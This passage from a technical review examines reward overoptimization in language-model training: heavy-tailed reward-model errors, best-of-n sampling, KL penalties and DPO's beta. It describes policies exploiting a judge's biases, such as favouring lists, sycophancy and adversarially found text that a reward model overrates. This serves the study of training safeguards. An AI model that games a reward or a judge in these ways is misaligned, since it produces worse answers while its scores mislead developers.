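With the original scores, the KL penalty worked acceptably. With the scores raised to higher powers, the proxy reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. The judge still ranked every pair of responses the same way, so the collapse came from the size of the scores alone. The researchers tested only a penalty coefficient of 1, so the experiment doesn't show how much a stronger penalty would have helped. Adding random heavy-tailed noise to the scores gave a similar result.

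### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* measured the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling with 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random text and Starling's scores for Llama's responses were both close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could point to a heavy tail. Llama's responses are the better guide, because a policy starts training with text like theirs rather than random tokens. The researchers measured the whole score and inferred that the error within it is light-tailed too.

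Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for text that Starling would overrate. Over 1,000 iterations, an algorithm changed tokens to raise the score. The best input scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for an ordinary response, but Llama gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. Using this input 1% of the time would take

$$0.01 \times (1{,}339.70 + \ln 0.01) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

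and raise the average score by only $0.01 \times (2.2377 - 0.3329)$, or about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0257, which doesn't match its own formula.) With the same divergence, a policy could always write responses from the top one in 630,000 by score.

This input is worth using only if the KL coefficient is small. At 0.1, the penalty for always writing it would be 134 points, while the gain is only 1.9. At 0.001, the coefficient used to train DeepSeek-R1, the penalty would be 1.3 points, less than the gain. A light tail is therefore little help if the penalty is weak enough, although the two settings are not directly comparable because their rewards have different scales.

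A newer reward model gave similar results on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on competition mathematics problems. In all nine additional cases it checked, the top 20% of scores closely followed the tail of a normal distribution, although the lower scores were distributed irregularly.

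Tail measurements are easy to get wrong. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the tail index for the toxicity of text from four language models. This index is positive for tails like $t^{-3}$, zero for exponential and normal tails, and negative for scores with a hard upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

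A separate problem was that the tail estimates depended on the scale of the scores. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, all four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with indices from 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the indices were between −0.18 and 0. Zhou also notes that *Catastrophic Goodhart* didn't check whether its estimates stayed stable when the cutoff for the tail changed.

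The 16,000 responses were probably enough to detect a tail like $t^{-3}$, if it had been common. The top 5% contains 800 scores, so by the formula Zhou uses, the standard error of the index would be about 0.05, which is small compared with the index of 0.33 for a $t^{-3}$ tail. But some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, have an index of zero, so an index near zero doesn't prove that the tail is light.

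Measurements on ordinary responses can also miss errors that appear only when a policy is trained against the judge. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small policy against the same Skywork model whose scores had followed a normal tail on mathematics problems. They passed the policy's token IDs directly to the reward model, without the prompt. With a KL penalty, the distribution of rewards developed an upper tail heavier than a normal one. The Skywork score kept rising, while a separate reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. The setup is artificial, since developers normally give the judge the prompt and readable text, but it shows that the tail of a judge's scores depends on which policy writes the responses.

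### Best-of-n sampling

Unlike a KL limit, best-of-$n$ sampling prevents any response from becoming more than $n$ times as likely as under the reference policy. Raising a one-in-a-billion response to 1% would therefore take at least ten million samples. Best-of-$n$ sampling also has a KL divergence from the reference policy of at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.2 nats for 512 samples. In the $t^{-3}$ example, keeping the highest of 512 errors raises the average error by about 9, while a policy limited to a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats can raise it by 15.

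Zhang and colleagues prove that with best-of-$n$ sampling, the average reward grows no faster than $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$, up to constants, when the tail shrinks like $e^{-t^\theta}$. A normal tail has $\theta = 2$, and tails with $\theta$ below 1 are heavy. With a KL limit and a heavy tail, the average reward can grow without bound. The $t^{-3}$ error has a heavier tail than any in this family, and under best-of-$n$ it grows faster, in proportion to $n^{1/3}$. They conclude that best-of-$n$ avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart, but their theorem limits only the judge's score, and true quality can fall even when that score rises slowly.

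*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains when this happens in terms of how strongly an extreme score indicates quality. Suppose a response scores 10, its quality is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the error added to it is normal with a standard deviation of 1. An error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so its quality is almost certainly 1. Now suppose a response scores 100 and the error has a $t^{-3}$ tail. An error of 99 is only 4% more likely than an error of 100, so the score is almost no evidence of quality. Choosing the highest score from a very large sample is then hardly better than choosing at random.

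Errors with an exponential tail lie between these cases. Each extra point of error is less likely by the same factor, so beyond some point expected quality stops rising with the score but does not fall. Gui and colleagues prove that, as $n$ grows, average quality approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with exponential ones, and returns to the reference policy's average with heavy-tailed ones. The proof assumes that quality is bounded and independent of the error.

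They checked the theory in 162 simulated settings, which combined three distributions of true quality, nine kinds of error, and six levels of correlation between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. For each setting, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 responses and measured the quality of the highest-scoring response as the number of samples grew. Many of the errors followed Student's $t$ distribution, whose tail shrinks roughly like $t^{-\nu}$, where $\nu$ is the number of degrees of freedom.

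In the 54 settings where quality was spread evenly between two limits, the results were:

| Error | Average true quality up to 512 samples |
|---|---|
| Normal | Kept rising |
| Exponential on both sides (Laplace) | Levelled off, with no clear fall |
| Student's $t$, 30 degrees of freedom | Kept rising |
| Student's $t$, 10 degrees of freedom | Mixed, near the point where falls begin to appear |
| Student's $t$, 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom | Rose and then fell at all six correlations |
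| Normal, with a size proportional to quality | Kept rising |

Quality fell later and by less when the judge was more accurate. With 2.5 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.5, quality peaked at 12 samples and had dropped by half a standard deviation at 512. With a correlation of 0.95, it peaked at 32 samples and dropped by 0.3 standard deviations. With 6 degrees of freedom and the same correlation of 0.95, it peaked at 128 samples and dropped by 0.02. Quality also fell clearly in 28 of the 54 settings where it could take only two values, and in 17 of the 54 where it was normally distributed and unbounded.

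The tail with 30 degrees of freedom is also heavy, so quality must eventually fall there too, but only with far more than 512 samples. Gui and colleagues prove that no test with a fixed number of samples can rule out a later fall. If a judge wildly overrates one response in a million, best-of-512 sampling will lose at most 0.05% of the range of quality, whatever the errors look like. Reinforcement learning can sample many more than 512 responses, and each time it finds an overrated one, it can make such responses more common.

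Best-of-$n$ uses only the order of the scores, so raising them to the eighth power would not have changed its choices. Compressing extreme scores can make a KL penalty effective again, but best-of-$n$ will still choose the same responses if the compression preserves their order. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose adjusting how strongly selection favors high scores based on the estimated tail, though they use "heavy tail" for bounded scores with many responses near the maximum.

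### Light tails are not enough

Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall during training, although the theorem for light-tailed errors would predict that quality keeps improving. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes the difference to the theorem's assumption that error and quality are independent. Responses that a judge greatly overrates may tend to be bad for the same reason that it overrates them. The paper also considers two other explanations: Gao and colleagues' reward models may have had heavy tails, or the search for overrated text may have missed heavy tails in the open reward models. Dependence between error and quality seems the most plausible explanation, because later work shows that it can make gold reward fall even without heavy tails.

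Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used several recent reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. If both sets of scores are normal, the widest distribution eventually supplies the highest score. Best-of-$n$ then picks more correct answers at first and more wrong ones later, with the change around

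$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for correct ($c$) and wrong ($w$) answers. If correct answers average 1 point more and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, the change comes at about 260 samples.

The same numbers show how a KL penalty would handle this kind of error. By the formula of Shapira and colleagues, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

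$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{0.345}{\lambda^2}\right),$$

where 0.345 is half the difference between the two variances. With a coefficient of 0.69, the odds roughly double, which is the best possible result. Below 0.345, training makes correct answers less common than they were at the start, and at 0.1 it nearly eliminates them. So a strong enough penalty does protect against light-tailed errors that depend on quality. With heavy-tailed errors, no coefficient is strong enough.

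Gui and colleagues found the same problem in simulations where the judge's errors were normally distributed but larger for bad responses. Quality peaked early and then fell at four of the six correlations. In the worst case, picking the judge's favorite of 512 responses gave a worse result than picking one at random. The judge still ranked 83% of pairs correctly in one of the failing settings.

Failures of this kind were uncommon with real reward models. Gui and colleagues tested 13 of them on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations, all on a programming task, the four highest-scoring responses were worse than average. Most of these reward models were poor at the task, so selection hurt from the start. Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a clear rise and then a fall, peaking at two samples and losing 5.9 percentage points by 32. The wrong programs with the highest scores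 were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more often had documentation and explanatory text. That looks more like a bias toward polish than a few extreme errors, though the comparison doesn't prove what caused the high scores.

### Bounded scores and cheap biases

A judge that grades from 0 to 1 can't have heavy-tailed scores. Strictly speaking, no judge of language models can, because a model with a limited context can read only finitely many texts, so the scores have a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* therefore treats an error as heavy-tailed in effect if it can become very large and follows a heavy-tailed distribution over its range.

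Developers can remove the problem by clipping the scores. If they clipped the $t^{-3}$ error at 100, a policy could raise the average by about 15 only by writing responses with the maximum error 15% of the time. With this construction, the divergence would be 1.65 nats and could no longer shrink toward zero. Developers would have to clip each score, because limiting only the average would still let a policy reach a high value with almost no divergence. Clipping also has a drawback when the extreme values are real. In the paper's example, an agent that trades stocks would no longer learn from the full size of very large gains and losses.

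Limiting the score to a fixed range makes catastrophic Goodhart impossible but doesn't remove an ordinary bias. For scores between 0 and 1, Mroueh's bound for bounded rewards implies that a policy can raise the average by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 0.012 at 0.0003 nats. But if the judge adds 0.2 to the score of any response with a list, a penalty coefficient of 0.05 restrains the policy about as little as 0.1 did with the 60% preference. Lists again go from 5% of responses to about three quarters, at a KL of 1.7 nats. The average score rises by only 0.14, far below the limit of 0.91 at that KL.

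A bias toward lists also behaves differently from heavy-tailed errors when developers lower the KL coefficient. Once every response contains a list, the policy can't gain more from the judge's bonus for lists, but further training can still improve quality if the judge rewards it. The lists remain because the judge would give a lower score to any response without one.

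## What does beta restrain in DPO, and what does it leave free?

Beta limits how far DPO shifts the relative probability of the two responses in a training pair. It doesn't directly limit the probability of responses that appear in no pair, so a policy can fit its preference data closely and still end up far from the reference policy. The KL penalty in online training covers those responses too, because it applies to whatever the policy generates.

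### Where each method measures drift

For a training pair, let

$$\rho = h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)$$

be the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. The gap is zero at the start and grows as the policy favors the preferred response more strongly than the reference policy does. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, work out how losses of this type behave while the gap is small. For DPO, the loss is then approximately

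$$\ln 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho] + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho^2],$$

where the averages are over the pairs in the data. Widening the gap lowers the loss through the middle term, and the last term resists by penalizing the gap's square. A larger beta strengthens the resistance relative to the push.

The KL penalty also acts as a penalty on squared log-ratios, because its gradient is the average gradient of the estimator $k_2$. But it averages over the policy's current responses, while DPO averages over pairs collected before training. If the policy starts writing a new kind of response, the KL penalty applies as soon as one is sampled, whereas DPO never computes that response's probability.

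Tang and colleagues built a toy example in which the pair penalty had several low points far from the reference policy, so reducing the penalty didn't always reduce the KL divergence. They then trained language models to summarize text and tracked both quantities. The two rose together when beta was large, but when beta was small, the penalty grew quickly and predicted the divergence poorly. They agree best close to the reference policy, where training starts.

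### A close fit with infinite divergence

Song and colleagues use an example with three possible responses to show that a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy can be infinite even when its implied rewards are almost correct for every response the reference policy writes. The reference policy writes each of the first two responses half the time and never writes the third. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ never writes the third either. If another policy's implied rewards for the first two responses are both too low by 0.01, and beta is 0.1, the probability of each is $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905, times its probability under $\pi^*$. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third response, and the KL divergence is infinite because the reference policy gives that response zero probability.

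Both implied rewards are within 0.01 of the true rewards, and the difference between them is exactly right. DPO's loss depends only on that difference, so this policy has the lowest possible loss. A policy that gives the third response a 99% probability has the same loss, as long as the probabilities of the first two keep the same ratio.

A real language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but it could still be large. If the reference policy wrote the third response once in a million times, a policy that wrote it half the time would have a divergence of 6.2 nats. If the third response were the string of 100 random tokens from earlier, a policy that wrote it half the time would have a divergence of about 345 nats.

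The response missing from the pairs can also be an ordinary one. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where the reference policy writes three responses equally often but the pairs contain only two of them. The data then determine the ratio between the probabilities of those two but not the probability of the third, so infinitely many policies are optimal.

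Online training has a limit that DPO lacks. Suppose the judge's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy incurs no penalty, and the online optimum $\pi^*$ must do at least as well on the penalized objective. Its gain in average reward must therefore cover its penalty:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] \;\le\; 2R.$$

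The KL divergence is therefore at most $2R/\lambda$. For $R = 1$ and a penalty coefficient $\lambda$ of 0.1, the limit is 20 nats. This rules out infinite drift, but a policy needs only 3.0 nats to go from showing a feature in 5% of responses to showing it in all of them. With 20 nats, it could always do something that the reference policy does once in 485 million responses.

The limit depends on bounded scores, which developers often ensure by clipping or normalizing them. In DPO, the implied reward is beta times a log-ratio, which has no upper bound.

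Song and colleagues also prove that DPO comes close to the optimum if it fits the data well and no policy can make any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does. This guarantee is almost useless for text, because the reference policy writes the random string with probability $10^{-300}$, so $C$ is at least $10^{300}$. Online training needs a similar condition only for policies within $2R/\lambda$ nats of the reference, though Song and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio can be enormous even for these policies.

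Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, object that it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce the policy in the example. The objection is fair, because the proof shows only that a bad policy can fit the data perfectly, and training might still find a better one. DPO's loss neither rewards nor prevents moving probability to the third response, so the outcome depends on the network and the optimizer.

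### What beta does to each update

Rafailov and colleagues give the gradient of the loss. For one pair, an update moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)\,\big[\nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term in the DPO gradient directs the update toward making the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Beta appears only in the weight in front of that term. If the preferred response won because it contained a list, the update pushes the model toward the list at every beta. In a batch, beta can change the average direction by changing how much each pair counts, but it can't reverse the direction of any pair's push.

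The weight starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the gap grows. It halves by the time the gap reaches $1.1/\beta$, which is 1.1 nats for a beta of 1 and 11 nats for a beta of 0.1. If a pair has several labels that disagree, some of them shrink the gap, and the opposing updates balance when the gap equals the judge's bonus divided by beta. For the judge with a 60% preference and a beta of 0.1, that is 4.05 nats.

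Beta therefore affects both the size of the updates and the point where they fade, and these effects can oppose each other. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, finds that at a fixed learning rate, the policy moves furthest at an intermediate beta. A simple case shows why. Suppose plain gradient descent trains on one pair with a single label, and the squared length $G$ of the gradient of $\rho$ stays constant. After $t$ small steps with learning rate $\eta$, the gap satisfies

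$$\beta\rho + e^{\beta\rho} = 1 + \beta^2 \eta\, G\, t.$$

If $\eta G t$ is 1,000, the results are:

| $\beta$ | Gap in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 1 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 |

When beta is very small, the updates are too weak to move the policy much, which Kruzhilov calls a dead zone. Optimizers such as Adam offset part of this weakness because they rescale the gradient by its recent size. When beta is large, the updates fade early. Kruzhilov also found that runs with almost the same loss curves can differ several-fold in KL divergence, so the loss is a poor indicator of drift.

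### When each pair has one label

If one response wins every time, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward between the two responses, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, whatever beta is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues conclude that DPO's regularization weakens as preferences become more one-sided and disappears when one response always wins.

Most preference datasets consist almost entirely of such preferences. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) notes that a pair usually has one label or at most a few. With a single label, the recorded preference is always 100%, even if the judge would have chosen the other response 40% of the time. Adding labels helps slowly. If a judge prefers one response 80% of the time, three independent labels still all agree in 52% of cases. Extra labels would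 not help at all if they came from a language-model judge that always gives the same answer to the same question.

A reward model learns from the same labels with a loss of the same form, so in principle its scores should also grow without limit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the scores stay finite because developers regularize reward models. The KL penalty therefore still has an effect when the policy trains on those scores. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it loses this protection.

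One test of the argument used a policy with three possible responses and one label for each of the three pairs. The first response won both of its comparisons. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on that response at every beta tested. In a second test, one response never won, and DPO drove its probability to zero at every beta.

Their alternative is identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

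$$\Big(\rho - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

IPO gives each label a finite target for the gap. With a beta of 0.1, the target for a response that always wins is 5 nats, and the loss pushes the gap back down if it exceeds that. If two responses start out equally likely and the first always wins, DPO ends with the first at 100% for any beta. IPO ends with it at 99.3% for a beta of 0.1, 62% for a beta of 1 and 51% for a beta of 10.

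The same beta also restrains the policy more in IPO than in DPO. For a judge that prefers lists 60% of the time, IPO's optimum at a beta of 0.1 has a gap of 1 nat, compared with 4.05 for DPO. If 5% of responses contain lists before training, about 13% do at IPO's optimum, compared with 75% at DPO's. A developer could get the same result from ideal DPO by raising beta to about 0.4, so this isn't evidence that IPO can detect a bias. IPO's advantage is that beta still restrains the policy when each pair has only one label.

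However, IPO doesn't control responses outside the pairs. Song and colleagues prove that it can fail in the three-response example just as DPO can, because its loss fixes the ratio between the probabilities of the first two responses but allows any probability for the third.

Fisch and colleagues also get finite targets, by training a reward model first and then fitting the policy's gaps to the differences between the reward model's scores. To test this on a biased judge, they built sets of 30,000 pairs of summaries in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. Their method, especially a version that allows for errors in the reward model, did better than DPO and IPO on the biased sets and about as well on unbiased data. But a reward model trained on biased labels learns the bias too. To address this, one version used five reward models trained on data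 with different preferences for length, which is possible only when developers already know what the bias is.

### Where the probability goes

During DPO training, the preferred response often becomes less likely along with the rejected one. The gap between them can still grow if the rejected response loses probability faster. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) found that the combined probability of the two responses declined steadily, so the probability must have gone to responses outside the pair. The paper infers that similar responses probably lose probability too.

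Fisch and colleagues prove an extreme case, assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each response separately. A policy then reaches the lowest loss if it gives the rejected responses zero probability and the preferred ones any probability above zero. Such a policy may put nearly all its probability on text that appears nowhere in the data. Beta can slow the approach to such a policy, but it doesn't change which policies reach the lowest loss.

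In a very simple language model that ignores word order, DPO training moves probability from the preferred response to a string that repeats a single token, the one whose count in the preferred response most exceeds its count in the rejected response. If the preferred response differs mainly in having more bullet points, that string is all bullets. The preferred response also loses probability faster when the two responses are similar, so pairs that differ only in formatting would be among the worst affected. Real language models take account of word order and are much less likely to write nothing but bullets.

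*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect" in which DPO pushes down a response that was already unlikely, and most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already common. The policy can then get stuck repeating common phrases. The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer so unlikely when DPO pushes it down.

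In online training, the judge scores whatever the policy writes, so its scores can correct some of this drift. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared DPO with GRPO on a task that required a strict answer format. With GRPO, every format error in the policy's own responses earned a reward of −1. DPO with a low beta often broke the format, which the paper attributes to changes in the probabilities of all the responses outside the pairs.

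A biased judge makes this feedback less useful, since it may reward a new exploit when the policy produces one. With a fixed dataset, DPO can't search for such exploits. It can still learn biases already in the labels, and it can drift into text that no judge has evaluated, but no judge rewards that drift.

### Adding a KL penalty to DPO

Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), introduced by Song and colleagues, adds a KL penalty on fresh responses to DPO's loss. Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of pairs. It also samples new responses from the current policy, compares the probabilities that the current and reference policies assign to them, and penalizes the divergence. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO needs no reward model and gives the policy no new scores to exploit.

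They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with Pythia models of two sizes. Both methods trained for one pass through the data with a beta of 0.05, and HyPO's KL coefficient was 0.0001. GPT-4 judged the summaries. The results are averages over three runs:

| Model size | Method | KL in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
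| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

The fall in KL divergence is much larger than the variation between runs. The evidence on quality is weaker, because the smaller model's win rate rose by about 4 points with a standard deviation of about 2.5 across runs. The larger model's 6-point rise is more convincing. In a longer experiment with five passes through the data, HyPO also drifted less than DPO.

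HyPO's policies still moved far from the reference model. A divergence of 27 nats is enough to take nine independent features from 5% of responses each to all of them. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO's 44.9 nats was more than 0.8 nats per token. The HyPO results show that DPO leaves a lot of drift unchecked, but they don't show that removing some of it reduces judge bias, because GPT-4 has biases of its own and nobody measured particular features in the summaries.

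Song and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for general chat. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test graded by a language model, was 8.10 before training, 7.75 after DPO and 8.09 after HyPO. HyPO also penalized long responses in this experiment, so the KL penalty may not explain the whole difference. Sampling also increased training time from 3 hours to 18. On the summarization task, HyPO's win rates remained below those that earlier work had reported for PPO.

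### What else holds DPO in place

DPO usually works much better than the worst cases suggest, partly because nobody trains until the loss reaches its minimum. In the one-pair example with a beta of 0.1, the gap reaches 22 nats, and reaching 45 would take about nine times as much training. With a beta of 1, doubling the training adds only about 0.7 nats. The gap has no limit, but it grows so slowly that beta, the learning rate and the number of steps together determine its final size. Halving the learning rate has the same effect here as halving the number of steps.

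However, Fisch and colleagues point out that training goes wrong sooner on pairs of similar responses, so a developer who stops training early enough to prevent this may stop before the policy has learned from the other pairs.

Generalization also helps, because a language model can't adjust each response separately. Song and colleagues simulated a policy with 100 possible responses, each described by 16 numbers, and trained it on comparisons among 50 that did not include the best response. Both DPO and online training made the best response more likely and the preferred responses in the data less likely, so falling probabilities for preferred responses are not always a bad sign. When the researchers dropped these numbers and treated 500 responses as unrelated, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses without any evidence that they were good.

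For a bias toward lists, generalization can restore much of beta's effect. Suppose 10,000 pairs each have one label, and the judge picks the list in 60% of them. If the policy memorized every label, the gaps would grow without limit, in favor of the list in 6,000 pairs and against it in 4,000. If the policy could change only its general tendency to write lists, the 10,000 labels would act like repeated labels for a single comparison. With a beta of 0.1, the gap in favor of lists would then stop growing at 4.05 nats, as in the ideal case. Beta would limit the bias about as much as a penalty coefficient of the same size, and either one would let lists spread from 5% of responses to 75%.

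Generalization can also lower the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, A, B and C, which start out equally likely and have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, and raising it makes A more likely and B less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. Since A usually wins, DPO raises the parameter, and B, the best response, becomes rarer. With a beta of 1, B falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.85. With a beta of 10, B falls only to 30%. Online training with the correct rewards would move the parameter the other way, and so would DPO if the data contained equal numbers of all three comparisons.

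## What happens to a DPO-trained model when beta is raised or lowered?

Lowering beta usually lets a DPO policy move further from the reference policy, and past some point its answers get worse. Raising beta limits the damage, but the policy also learns less from the preference data. In short runs or at very low values, a smaller beta can instead leave the policy closer to where it started. Researchers have measured how beta affects drift, writing quality and confident mistakes, but they have much less evidence on how well it keeps a policy from exploiting a judge's bias.

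### Divergence and quality

In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reported an early sweep of beta. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries, using DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), whose loss stops pushing a pair apart once beta times the gap reaches 1. They trained each combination of model size and loss at seven values of beta for one pass through the data. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

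With all three losses, a lower beta allowed a higher KL divergence by the end of training. As divergence increased, win rates rose and then fell, much as gold reward does in online reinforcement learning. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold reward also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in the square root of the divergence fitted about as well as their curve, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for their particular formula.

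In the runs that drifted furthest, quality peaked after a quarter of the data, or about 180 of 720 updates, then declined while the divergence kept growing. At that point the policy had not trained on any pair twice, so repetition can't explain the decline.

Under the same settings, the smallest model drifted furthest from its reference model, and its quality started to fall almost immediately. The largest model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO also had lower divergence than DPO at the same beta, as expected, because its loss narrows the gap between the preferred and rejected responses when it grows too wide. SLiC's loss only stops widening the gap, and SLiC did no better than DPO. Stopping at a set gap for each pair may therefore not be enough if updates on other pairs keep widening it.

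Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at picking the preferred response predicted the win rate. A smaller KL budget also didn't make the policies less dependent on superficial features, since it made their log-ratios follow response length more closely. The researchers suggest that a model with little room to change relies on the simplest features that predict the labels. If so, raising beta could make a simple bias a larger part of what the policy learns.

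They also trained small recurrent networks on a toy task with a single preference pair, at betas of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. At all three values, a large share of the probability could end up on sequences outside the pair, though results varied a lot between repeats. This fits the earlier point that DPO's loss doesn't control the probability of responses it never compares.

### Why papers disagree about beta

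Some papers describe beta's effect in opposite ways. *TrueBrief* (2026), which trains small models to summarize, says that lower values make updates more aggressive. *SP²DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) says that larger values make updates stronger and smaller ones keep the policy closer to the reference. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) also treats a larger beta as stronger pressure to fit the preferences.

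Each description is right for part of training, because a larger beta makes updates stronger at first but also makes them fade at a smaller gap.

The earlier example of one pair with a single label shows how the two effects combine. The table gives the gap in nats after different amounts of training, measured as the learning rate times the number of steps times the squared gradient length $G$:

| Amount of training | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 1$ |
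|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 22 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 44 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 218 | 69 | 11.5 |

Early in training, the policy with the largest beta has moved furthest from its starting point. The policy with a beta of 0.1 later overtakes it, and the one with a beta of 0.01 eventually overtakes both. Two researchers using the same loss and data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about beta if they stopped training at different times.

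Kruzhilov observed this kind of reversal in a language model. He trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset with plain gradient descent, using five random seeds for each beta. At the first update, the gradient was proportional to beta to within about 2% across a 20-fold range. But after the third pass through the data, the runs with a beta of 0.002 overtook those with 0.01 in KL divergence from the reference model, and they ended at 0.83 nats per token compared with 0.54. At the lowest betas, the policy stayed close to the reference.

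His explanation assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the weight on its update, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)$, falls below some tolerance $\tau$. The final gap is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right).$$

If beta is below $2\tau$, the weight is too small from the start and the policy hardly moves. The gap is widest at a beta of about $4.6\tau$ and shrinks above that. In this experiment, the tolerance $\tau$ was about 0.0006, which puts the peak near 0.003. By the formula, the gap is 59% of its largest value at a beta of 0.01 and 11% at 0.1. The usual range for DPO is therefore well above the peak in this setup, so raising beta within that range holds the policy back. The tolerance depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so the peak will differ in other setups.

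Beta's effect also depends on the optimizer. Adam and RMSProp offset much of beta's effect on the speed of learning, so beta mainly affects where learning fades, and a lower beta gives more drift. The 2024 sweep used RMSProp, which may be why it found this usual relationship. However, Kruzhilov found that updates still became too weak at very small betas with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

Reported margins can also mislead, because DPO software commonly reports the gap multiplied by beta, and this product can grow while the gap shrinks. In the table's row for 10,000, raising beta from 0.1 to 1 doubles the product from 4.6 to 9.2, but the gap falls from 46 nats to 9.2. Pollanen's preference margins rose from 1.4 at the lowest beta to 8.3 at the highest, with a dip in between. If those margins include the factor of beta, their rise doesn't show that the policy moved further.

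Many sweeps also keep the learning rate fixed, so changing beta changes the speed of training as well as the strength of regularization. *Pre-DPO* (2025) first compared seven values of beta from 0.005 to 1.0 at one learning rate, then tuned the learning rate for the best two settings. This corrects part of the problem, but it still excludes any beta that did badly in the first stage only because training was too slow or too fast at that learning rate.

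### Sycophancy and confident errors

Pollanen's sweep is one of the few to include a feature that judges favor, in this case sycophancy. It covered 13 values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.1 on Mistral-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B. Each run had 200 steps with four pairs per step. Pollanen scored the models on 14 short probe questions by comparing the log-probability per token of correct and incorrect answers. A positive score means the model favored the correct answer.

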